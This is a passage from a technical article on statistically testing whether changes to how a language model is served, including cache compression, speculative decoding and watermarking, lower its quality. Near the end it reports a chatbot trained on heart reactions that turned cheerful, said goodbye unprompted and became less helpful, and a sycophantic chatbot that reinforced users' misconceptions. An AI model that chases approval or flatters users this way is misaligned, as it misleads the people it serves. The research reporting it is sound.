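The bounds in the table apply to a pooled average in which MMLU-Pro has 48% of the weight and IFEval 2%. These weights depend only on how many questions each benchmark contains. If all six benchmarks counted equally, the loss from the 8-bit cache on the 8B Llama would fall from 0.79 to 0.41 points. Its upper bound would fall from 1.10 to about 0.9, so the 8-bit cache would pass the 1-point margin. For the 4-bit Mistral, equal weights would raise the loss from 0.87 to 1.55 points.

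A company should fix each benchmark's weight in advance, ideally to match the mix of requests its users send. If benchmark i has weight w_i, measured loss L_i and standard error SE_i, the weighted average loss is Σ w_i L_i and its standard error is √(Σ w_i² SE_i²). A small benchmark with a large weight can make this average much less precise.

Even in a well-weighted average, gains in one area can cancel losses in another. The company could make the stronger claim that the candidate is non-inferior on every benchmark. The next table gives the results for the 8-bit cache on the 8B Llama, with upper bounds again recalculated from the published counts.

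| Benchmark | Questions lost | Questions gained | Measured loss (points) | Upper bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 479 | 393 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| BBH | 250 | 234 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| MATH | 448 | 347 | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| GPQA | 25 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| MuSR | 16 | 20 | −0.53 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 23 | 23 | 0.00 | 2.06 |

With a 2-point margin, the candidate passes on the pooled average but fails on two of the six benchmarks, MATH and IFEval. Its MATH score fell by about 2 points. Its IFEval score did not fall, but 541 questions are too few to rule out a 2-point loss.

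A procedure that requires every test to succeed is called an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. It needs no correction for the number of tests. A candidate with an unacceptable loss on even one benchmark can be approved only if it passes the test on that benchmark, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only lower its chances. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that the procedure is usually stricter than its nominal level. For example, if the candidate has unacceptable losses on two independent benchmarks, the chance of a false pass is at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

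Requiring a candidate to pass every test reduces power. If six independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless candidate, it passes all six only 26% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), on experiments with live products, finds that a company requiring every non-inferiority test to succeed must adjust the type II error rate but not the type I rate. To keep overall power at 80% or more, the company can divide the 20% chance of failure equally among the six tests, giving each about 97% power. At a discordance rate of 14% and a margin of 2 points, each benchmark then needs about 4,240 questions instead of 2,164.

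Existing benchmarks often can't meet such a requirement. At the discordance rates in the table, a candidate with no loss on any benchmark would pass all six tests with a 2-point margin only about 36% of the time, mainly because it would fail on IFEval more than half the time.

A practical compromise is to require non-inferiority on the average and on a few critical tasks, and to report intervals for the rest. The 4-bit Mistral shows why the critical tasks need their own tests. Its pooled loss was less than 1 point, but its IFEval score fell from 64.0% to 58.4%. A business that relies on the model to follow formatting instructions might find that drop unacceptable, yet the upper bound on the pooled loss would still be well inside a 2-point margin.

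The company has to name the critical tasks before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the candidate failed on instruction-following, a team could decide that the task was never critical. Naming the critical tasks early also shows which benchmarks the company needs to write more questions for, such as IFEval. A large unexpected loss on any other task should still delay the launch until somebody checks it on new questions.

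### Losses that fall on some groups

Averages can hide changes within a single benchmark too. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 social bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. The rate was 21% on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations, and 13–14% on BBQ, which poses questions with too little information to answer, and IAT, which asks the model to assign positive and negative words to social groups.

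The flips were not spread evenly across groups, so they might do harm even though equal numbers went in each direction. Across all the models, biased BBQ responses fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. In any single quantized model, the largest change for short people was a fall of 14.1%, and the largest for men was a rise of 18.6%, in a different model.

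Some of these figures probably overstate the damage. On the conversational datasets, another language model, Llama Guard 3, judged which responses were biased. When Hua and colleagues checked its judgments, only 40–55% of the changes it reported on some datasets were real. The BBQ and IAT results are more reliable in this respect because those datasets have fixed answer options. The most extreme group results are also likely to be partly due to chance, since they are the largest of many. Conversely, a bias score may have changed even if the test found no significant change.

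The study gives good reason to test groups separately, but with dozens of groups the all-must-pass rule would reject almost every candidate. A company could name the groups for which biased answers would do the most harm, set a margin for each, and collect enough questions about them. It should also rerun the current configuration to find out how many responses flip even when the configuration stays the same.

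### Choosing among many candidates on the same questions

So far the company has tested one candidate, but in practice engineers may try dozens of temperatures or system prompts and submit the one with the best score. Suppose they try eight candidates, each with a true loss exactly equal to the margin and therefore a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one would pass 34% of the time. Running all eight on the same questions makes their results similar, which lowers this figure but still leaves it above 5%.

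The winner's score is also too high on average, because the highest score tends to belong to a candidate that was both good and lucky. This effect is called the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it on 14 public rankings. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, which 173 systems had attempted, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

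Xu and colleagues also split each benchmark at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The two scores differed by an average of 2.4 points, which is larger than the estimates for the full benchmarks partly because half a benchmark gives noisier scores. A company can remedy this inflation with the same kind of split, by choosing its candidate on one set of questions and running a single non-inferiority test on another. Keeping the questions private does not help, because the inflation comes from selecting on noisy scores rather than from leaked answers.

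An engineer who reuses the same questions over many rounds, adjusting a system prompt until it passes, may fit the prompt to those questions without improving it for users. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of error: picking the best of several candidates, running many tests, and designing later candidates in response to earlier results on the same questions. Standard corrections for multiple testing do not cover the third, because they assume that nobody used the test questions to design the candidates.

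To measure the problem, Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that predicts forest types from terrain data. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they tested several rules for accepting them. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. When the rule was to always take the change with the largest gain on a reused test set of 2,000 examples, 75 of about 390 acceptances over 30 runs were false. A test set five times as large barely helped, with 71 false acceptances out of about 426. Under the worst rule, 20.7% of acceptances were false.

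A Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons eliminated false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples it also blocked most real progress. Accuracy rose by 2.35 points, compared with about 7 under the best rules. Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, made no false acceptances and raised accuracy by 7.02 points. The model proposing the changes receives only the decision to accept or reject each one, and REUSE divides the permitted error across every possible sequence of earlier decisions. REUSE also let the model refine its changes on separate development data before submitting them, which probably explains part of its advantage over the Bonferroni rule.

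The rates may not carry over to serving a language model, because the task here was predicting forest types and the tests looked for improvements rather than acceptable losses. The sources of error do carry over, since a team searching for a cheaper configuration also chooses among noisy results and learns from earlier failures.

A company that plans ten launches a year has to consider its error rate across all of them. If all ten candidates had a loss exactly at the margin, separate tests at the 5% level would wrongly pass at least one about 40% of the time. Testing each at 0.5% would limit that risk to 5%, but at a discordance rate of 14% and a margin of 2 points, each test would need about 4,090 questions instead of 2,164. These error rates hold only if earlier results on the test questions did not shape later candidates. The company should therefore give engineers separate development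 questions and tell them only whether a candidate passed the final test.

Releasing the output for every question, as Singh recommends, conflicts with that secrecy because it would let engineers tune the next candidate to the test. The company can still release the outputs if it waits until it retires those questions and uses new ones for the next launch.

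## Can a proof that outputs are unchanged replace testing?

A few inference-time changes, such as speculative decoding and some watermarks, come with a mathematical proof that they leave the output distribution unchanged. If the proof holds for the software a company actually runs, the candidate cannot be less capable on any task, including tasks that no benchmark covers. That would be better evidence than any of the tests described so far, and much cheaper.

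### Why speculative decoding is exact

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives the rule for checking the small draft model's proposals against the full model, called the target. Let p(x) be the target's probability for a token x, and q(x) the draft model's.

1. The draft model proposes a token x, drawn from q.
2. The software keeps x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so it always keeps a token that the draft model has not overrated.
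3. If it rejects x, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q), so the replacement is always a token that the draft model underrated.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two tokens, A and B. The target model gives A 70% and B 30%, and the draft model gives A 40% and B 60%. The draft model proposes A 40% of the time, and the software always keeps it. It proposes B 60% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.3/0.6, or half the time. The software replaces the rejected half, 30% of all cases, with A, the only token whose probability is lower in the draft model than in the target. A therefore appears 40 + 30 = 70% of the time and B 30%, the same as the target's probabilities.

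In general, a token x enters the text as an accepted proposal with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These probabilities add up to p(x). Each token therefore has the right distribution given the text before it, and so does the whole response.

The proof holds for any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random. A bad draft model only reduces speed, because the software accepts fewer of its proposals. The acceptance rate is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, the same overlap that Helcig and colleagues used to judge compressed models. In the example it is 70%. The software applies temperature, top-k or top-p before comparing the probabilities, so the proof covers the target model with its usual sampling settings. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast with speculative decoding.

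### What relaxed rules give up

Every rejected proposal wastes computation, so engineers may be tempted to accept more. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no unbiased accept-or-replace rule can reject fewer proposals on average than standard speculative decoding, so a rule of this kind that accepts more must change the output distribution.

Leviathan and colleagues describe one way to do so, in which the software multiplies q(x) by a lenience factor l, between 0 and 1, before comparing it with p(x). With l = 0.5, the software in the example accepts B with probability 0.3/(0.5 × 0.6), which is 1. It never rejects anything, so the output follows the draft model's 40% and 60%. Leviathan and colleagues calculated that this setting would raise the speed-up on a translation task from 2.5 times to 3.1 times.

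Still, no token can have a probability above p(x)/l. In the example, B's probability doubles, the most that l = 0.5 allows. But the cap applies to each token separately, so a particular ten-token phrase could become up to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable. There is also no lower limit, so a correct token can become much less probable.

Xia, Ribar and Balanca (2026), in *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding*, compared several relaxed rules on hard reasoning benchmarks. The results depended heavily on the draft model. Most rules clearly lowered the scores when the draft model was small, as with the lightweight drafting modules that developers now bundle with many models. Some rules also slowed the service down because the model's outputs became long and rambling. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) notes that the papers proposing such rules mostly tested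 short outputs, of a few hundred tokens at most where they stated a limit. Rambling would be hard to detect in outputs that short.

With an 8-billion-parameter draft model and a 32-billion-parameter target, Xia and colleagues found that some relaxed rules did not reduce accuracy by more than measurement noise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because their main benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and collecting about 1,000 answers per setting cannot make up for that. The settings also did not carry over between tasks. The mildest setting of one rule reduced accuracy considerably more on AIME than on GPQA.

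Xia and colleagues conclude that a company using a relaxed rule has to re-evaluate the model on every task it cares about. They recommend first tuning how many tokens the draft model proposes at a time, because doing so under the strict rule gained about as much speed as relaxing the rule and needed no new evaluation.

### A watermark that preserves probabilities

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its model wrote. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how the software draws a token from them, using a procedure called tournament sampling:

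1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed. The seed looks random, but it is the same whenever those four tokens recur.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. It draws candidates from the model's distribution, often with repeats. A tournament with three rounds needs eight.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
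5. The winners meet in the next round, under new scores, until one token remains.

Anyone with the key can recompute the scores. Watermarked text has a higher average score than other text, because high-scoring tokens tended to win. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

A rigged tournament can preserve the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives A 70% and B 30%, and one round compares two candidates drawn from it. Both candidates are A 49% of the time, both are B 9% of the time, and they differ 42% of the time. When they differ, the seed determines which one wins.

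| Scores | Share of seeds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equal | 50% | 70% |
| A higher | 25% | 91% |
| B higher | 25% | 49% |
| Average over seeds | | 70% |

The seeds that favour A exactly offset those that favour B, but only when each match has two candidates. With three, the average probability of A falls to about 68%. Dathathri and colleagues call this version distortionary, and offer it to companies that will accept some loss of quality for a watermark that is easier to detect.

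A watermark can be "non-distortionary" for a single token, a single response or several responses, and each claim is stronger than the one before. The table shows only the single-token claim. If the same four tokens occur twice in a response, the same seed pushes the text in the same direction both times, which can cause loops. The software preserves the distribution of a whole response by switching the watermark off wherever the last four tokens have already occurred in it. Preserving the joint distribution of several responses also requires storing the contexts from earlier responses and switching the watermark off when they recur, which takes more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect.

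### When somebody draws several answers

Dathathri and colleagues mostly tested the version that preserves single responses. It starts every response with an empty memory, so two responses to the same prompt use the same seed for their first token. If that seed favours A, it favours A in both. Each response has the right distribution when averaged over seeds, but the two are more alike than they should be. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of diversity, though they found that SynthID-Text balanced diversity and detectability better than Gumbel sampling, an earlier watermark.

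Somebody who reads one answer loses nothing by this. But programmers often have a model write several programs and keep one that passes their tests, and they depend on the attempts being different. Suppose that in the example A leads to a right answer and B to a wrong one. Without a watermark, the chance that at least one of two answers is right is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. With a one-round tournament, it is

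0.5 × 91% + 0.25 × 99.2% + 0.25 × 74.0% = 88.8%.

More rounds make the choice depend more on the seed and less on chance. With 30 rounds, the chance that at least one of two answers is right is below 75%, so the second answer adds less than 5 points instead of the 21 it would add if the answers were independent. Single answers are still right 70% of the time, so a benchmark that takes one answer per question would show no loss.

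This is close to a worst case, because everything depends on one token with the same context in both responses. In longer responses, the seeds differ as soon as the last four tokens do, so much of the variety should return, though how much has to be measured. The article's main text reports benchmarks, human comparisons of paired responses to 3,000 questions, and an experiment on live users. In these evaluations, responses are assessed one at a time or against an unwatermarked one, and none measures the best of several. A company whose customers choose among several answers should run both configurations with as many draws as those customers use, and compare the share of questions with at least one right answer.

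### Where the proofs stop

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model performs billions of additions per token, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, who developed the method independently, allow for this in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). They claim only that the method preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics".

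Speculative decoding changes the order of arithmetic operations, since the target model checks several tokens in one pass instead of computing them one by one. Kaplan measured the effect by letting a model serve as its own draft model. With exact arithmetic, the draft and target distributions, p and q, would be identical and the software would accept every proposed token, but it rejected 0.7% of them.

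Other requests on the same machine can also affect the result, because servers process many requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks. The returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the next token) kept fluctuating around their averages. Sampling at a high temperature cannot explain this, because these probabilities are computed before any token is drawn.

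The current configuration therefore has no single exact distribution for a candidate to match. There is no obvious reason for rounding to make answers worse on average, and the reruns by Kübler and colleagues suggest that it usually doesn't. A company should still test the candidate under realistic traffic, since a test machine with little traffic will form different batches.

Faulty code is a bigger danger than rounding. An implementation of speculative decoding has to store intermediate results for two models, delete those for rejected tokens, and stop correctly when a draft runs past the end of a response. Kaplan's two bugs arose in such software, and in 2025 a fault in top-k sampling was among the bugs that degraded Claude's answers. Combining methods is also risky because separate proofs for speculative decoding and a watermark do not cover the two used together. Dathathri and colleagues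 had to design new algorithms for the combination, and one of these may slow generation while the other may weaken the watermark.

The proof covers the algorithm but not the software the company deployed, which has to be tested. One part of that test needs very little computing and no language model. An engineer can run the acceptance code a million times with the invented probabilities from the two-token example. Token A should come up 70% of the time, give or take about 0.1 percentage points. This would expose an error in the acceptance rule but not in the surrounding software, so the company also has to test the complete system.

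Chen and colleagues tested speculative decoding on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It scored 45.1% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling and 47.0% with speculative decoding, a gap of about three of the 164 problems. They called this parity and gave no confidence interval. A test of this size can catch a serious bug but cannot rule out a loss of a point or two, so the evidence that quality was unchanged came mostly from the proof that speculative decoding preserves the output distribution.

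### Comparing the outputs directly

Instead of grading answers, a company can test whether two configurations produce the same distribution of text. Researchers developed most of these tests for customers, who cannot see what a provider runs. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the analyst sends the same prompts to both systems many times and measures how similar the responses are. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

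average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose each response is a single token, either A or B, and one system writes A 70% of the time while the other writes it 60% of the time. Two responses from the first system match 58% of the time, two from the second match 52% of the time, and one from each match 54% of the time. The statistic is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. It would be zero on average if the systems were the same. The analyst can get a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the responses between the two samples, much as Kübler and colleagues did with graded answers.

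Gao and colleagues tried this on five models from the Llama and Mistral families. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten responses of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The altered versions used lower numerical precision or a watermark that distorts the probabilities. The test had a median power of 77.4%, but much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

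The test can miss some differences however many responses the analyst collects, because it compares the texts position by position. For example, one system might write "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. They never produce the same response, but each position contains A half the time in both, so the statistic is zero on average. Other measures of similarity avoid this problem but need far more data.

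Later tests are more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built one that compares average log probabilities for one token of output. They tried it on 290 slightly altered models, most of them changed by further training, pruning or random noise. They scored each test by how well it separated altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their test scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and would cost $0.14 instead of $146 for a year of hourly monitoring. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, supplied the log probabilities that the test needs.

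Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model can then change which token it outputs. They found such prompts for most of the 131 services they tried, and their test cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that used only the output text.

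A company testing its own model can see all the probabilities, so it can test a change such as a compressed cache by comparing them directly. For speculative decoding, it still needs to compare the text, because the acceptance step comes after the model computes its probabilities.

### When a test finds no change

These are all significance tests, so one with low statistical power can miss a real change, just as a small benchmark can. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three tests on compressed models, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, so a provider could have switched to either version and passed.

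Changes that affect only some requests are particularly hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a substitute model answered 20% of requests. If a fifth of the responses come from a different distribution, the overall distribution moves a fifth of the way towards it. The test statistic estimates a squared distance, so it shrinks to a twenty-fifth of what it would be if every response were substituted. A bug on one server in five would be equally hard to detect.

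A method described as testing for equivalence may only test for a difference. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of text such as sentiment and variety of words, and describes its method as determining whether two distributions "are equivalent". However, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can find a difference but cannot establish equivalence.

A company that relies on such a test should therefore report its power with the result. A lenience factor of 0.9 in the acceptance rule could be the positive control.

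### Changed is not the same as worse

With enough data, a test of equality will also reject changes that nobody minds. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they reworded the question slightly and wrote "R.A." with full stops. With 168,700 answers to each version, the p-value was practically zero.

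The proposed remedy is to collect many harmless rewordings, measure how much the answers vary among them, and flag a new question only when its answers fall outside that range. A company could do the same with system prompts. But this has the same weakness as using a model's run-to-run variation as the margin, because a model that overreacts to punctuation would have a wide range, and real harm could fall within it. An 8-point shift would matter a great deal if the question had a right answer.

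Kaplan found a clearer case of change without measurable harm. A lenient acceptance rule alters the output distribution by design, but the quality ratings stayed within Kaplan's equivalence margin. The draft model was a 4-bit copy of the target, so the two seldom disagreed by much. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that relaxing the acceptance rule works best with a strong draft model. An equality test with enough data would have rejected the lenient rule.

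The test would probably reject the non-distortionary watermark too. The guarantee for single responses averages over seeds, but a deployed service has one key, so an analyst who sends the same prompt many times keeps getting the same seed for the first token. In the one-round example, the analyst might see A 91% of the time instead of 70%. The proof and the test would both be correct, because the proof describes the average over seeds and the test samples outputs under one key.

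A company could try to reverse the burden of proof here as well, by requiring evidence that the two output distributions are close enough. A natural margin is an overlap of at least 99% between the distributions of whole responses, which guarantees that accuracy differs by at most 1 point on any task. But small differences at each token accumulate. For responses of 500 tokens, an overlap of 99% at every token guarantees an overall overlap of only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so accuracy could still fall by almost any amount. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would require an overlap of about 99.998% at every token. Few approximations will come near that, so a company that adopts an approximation still has to grade the model's answers.

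Equality tests are most useful for changes that should be exact. If a test finds a larger difference after a switch to strict speculative decoding than between reruns of the current configuration, engineers should look for a bug even if benchmark scores have not changed. A difference after an edit to the system prompt shows only that the edit took effect.

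## What can thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates show?

Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. The ratings come from real requests, including kinds that no benchmark contains, and the company can collect them almost for free. To test a change, it can run an A/B test, in which it sends a random part of its traffic to the candidate configuration and compares the ratings with those of the current one. Google ran a very large A/B test on its SynthID-Text watermark.

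### Twenty million Gemini responses

Dathathri and colleagues routed a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. They analysed about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. They concluded that the difference in quality and utility, as judged by people, was negligible. Google now watermarks Gemini's responses.

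Both rates were fractions of the ratings received, not of the responses shown. For each model, they therefore add up to 100%, and any rise in one is a fall in the other. The experiment produced one comparison, not two that happen to agree. (The two differences should then be the same size. A difference of about 0.015 points, rounded down once and up once, would explain why they are not.)

The sample size is therefore also the number of ratings, which must be far smaller than 20 million if Gemini's users rate as seldom as users of other services. Dathathri and colleagues do not give that number in the article's main text. They report that both differences were "well within the 95% confidence intervals", but they do not give the intervals or a margin. On its own, this shows only that a test of unknown power found no significant difference in either rate.

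Dathathri and colleagues also ran a controlled study in which raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. The 3,000 questions called for explanations of several sentences. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, whether or not the analysis included ties. If, for illustration, each question produced one judgment and half the judgments were ties, the 95% interval for the net preference would be about ±2.5 percentage points. Dathathri and colleagues published the responses and judgments, so anybody can calculate the real interval. They also found no significant difference on automatic benchmarks or in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

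Their conclusion is probably right. The watermark is non-distortionary, so in theory it should not lower the quality of single responses, and the other tests all fit that prediction. Unlike the proof, the live experiment tested the software that Google was about to deploy, under real traffic. A bug that spoiled a large share of answers would very likely have shown up in the ratings. But the ratings added less evidence than the figure of 20 million suggests, and a company that wants to change its temperature or system prompt has no such proof to rely on.

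### From responses to ratings

Suppose each configuration produces 10 million responses, users rate 1% of them, and 70% of the ratings are positive. (These numbers are invented because the real ones are unavailable.) Each configuration then has 100,000 ratings. The standard error of the difference in positive rates is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/100,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±0.4 points.

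In this example, the observed difference of 0.015 points has a standard error of 0.205 points, so its closeness to zero is not precise evidence of no change. Another week's traffic could easily have given −0.2 or +0.3. The lower bound at the 5% level would be 0.015 − 1.645 × 0.205, or about −0.32 points.

The actual rating rate may be lower than 1%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on a programming assistant called Cider Chat, found ratings on only about 200 turns (0.6% of all turns), from about 120 conversations (2% of all conversations). At a rating rate of 0.6% of turns, the interval in the example widens to about ±0.5 points.

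### How a serious fault becomes a small shift

Half a point may sound like a tight limit, but a fault that affects only some requests moves the overall rate very little. Suppose that the candidate breaks 3% of coding answers, that coding makes up 10% of the traffic, and that half of the broken answers get a thumbs-down where a working one would have got a thumbs-up. In the other half, the user does not notice or would have been unhappy anyway. The share of positive ratings falls by

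0.10 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 points, from 70% to 69.85%. With 100,000 ratings per configuration, an ordinary significance test would detect this fall only about 11% of the time. Programmers, meanwhile, would be getting 3 more failures in every 100 answers.

The table shows how many coding answers would have to break to shift the overall rate by the half-width of its 95% interval. The other invented assumptions are unchanged, including 10 million responses from each configuration.

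| Share of responses rated | Ratings per configuration | 95% interval (points) | Coding answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ±1.27 | 25% |
| 0.6% | 60,000 | ±0.52 | 10% |
| 1% | 100,000 | ±0.40 | 8% |
| 5% | 500,000 | ±0.18 | 4% |

A non-inferiority test that could rule out the 0.15-point fall, at the 5% level and with 80% power, needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.0015²,

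or about 1.15 million ratings per configuration. If users rate 1% of responses, that means 115 million responses from each, or more than eleven times the total in the Gemini experiment.

If the company analyzes coding ratings separately, it needs only a tenth as many responses. The same fault lowers the positive share among coding answers by 1.5 points, and ruling out a drop that large takes about 11,500 coding ratings per configuration, which the company can collect from about 11.5 million responses of all kinds. This works only if the company thought to check coding in advance and can sort requests by task. If the fault affects only one programming language or only long files, the other coding ratings will dilute it.

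Repeat users further increase the number of ratings needed, because some people click thumbs-up on nearly everything. If each rater gives five ratings on average and the intraclass correlation is 0.2 (both figures are invented), the earlier formula for grouped questions multiplies the number needed by 1.8, from 1.15 million to about 2.1 million.

This correction applies when the company assigns each user to one configuration. Google instead assigned each query, so a user who usually gives thumbs-up could rate answers from both configurations, and some of the effect of that habit would cancel out. But when queries are assigned separately, a user annoyed by an answer from one configuration may mark down the next answer, which came from the other. That shrinks the measured difference and makes a worse candidate look more like the current configuration.

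### A million prompts and a thousand reactions

Meta published an A/B test with enough detail to calculate its precision. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied "love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. They trained a model to predict which responses would receive a heart, then used its predictions as one of the rewards in training the chatbot. Although they changed the chatbot's training, testing a new sampler involves the same measurement problem.

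One experiment compared a baseline version with a moderate and an aggressive one, which gave increasing weight to predicted love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users reacted to about 0.1% of the baseline's responses, so a million prompts produced about 1,000 reactions. At that sample size, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.0045 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±0.009 points, or 9% of the baseline rate. An experiment of this size could not reliably distinguish a 5% fall in reactions from no change.

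The moderate version received 9.7% more reactions than the baseline, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent. If repeat users raised the true variance by only 17%, the interval would include zero. The evidence for the aggressive version's 28% increase is much stronger, with an interval from about 19% to 37%.

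The 28% rise in reactions is a reliable measurement of something other than quality. The aggressive version's helpfulness score, from a separate model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 16%. Training had made the chatbot more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to people who had given no sign of wanting to leave. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

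More data would have reduced the noise but not this bias. With a hundred million prompts per version, Meta would have had a narrower interval, but the estimate would still have been wrong about whether helpfulness rose or fell.

### Who chooses to rate

One source of bias is that users choose whether to rate. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system, documented in their own earlier filing, whose quality was 34% according to user ratings but 83% by their estimate of the true figure. If the gap arose only because dissatisfied users rated more often, they must have been about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied users.

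They also simulated the problem on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. As they made the selection more extreme, the error in the raw share of positive ratings grew from 25 to 43 points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without it, the versions they tried were still 22 to 33 points off, because many combinations of quality and willingness to rate can produce the same counts.

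The share of ratings that are positive can still be useful for comparing two configurations even if it misstates how many users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are always nine times as likely to rate as satisfied users, the positive share will be too low for both configurations, but it will still fall when quality falls. The comparison becomes unreliable when the candidate changes people's willingness to rate. In the next invented example, the candidate satisfies fewer users but has a warmer tone, so satisfied users rate 1.2% of responses instead of 1%. Dissatisfied users rate 2% under both configurations.

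| | Current configuration | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that satisfy the user | 80% | 78% |
| Thumbs-up per 100,000 responses | 800 | 936 |
| Thumbs-down per 100,000 responses | 400 | 440 |
| Positive share of ratings | 66.7% | 68.0% |

The positive share rises although satisfaction has fallen by 2 points, so a company that reported only this share, as Dathathri and colleagues did, would see an improvement. If it also counted thumbs-down per response, it would find a 10% increase. This increase does not prove harm, since the candidate might have encouraged people to rate, but it gives the company a reason to look further before launching.

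### Errors that users do not see

Even if users rated every response, the ratings would miss many errors. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so a fluent wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Some errors also appear only after the user has rated the response. A programmer who gives a thumbs-up to code that fails a week later is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

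In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots and tested them with novices working on technical problems. The chatbots behaved similarly, except that one tended to support the user's mistaken beliefs. That chatbot made it harder for the novices to correct their misconceptions, and most users did not notice its excessive sycophancy.

In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues saw users give love reactions to factual answers they perceived as correct, yet the model trained on a million examples was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. A new system prompt that made a model refuse less often could therefore raise the model's ratings even if the model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse.

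### Agreement and approval

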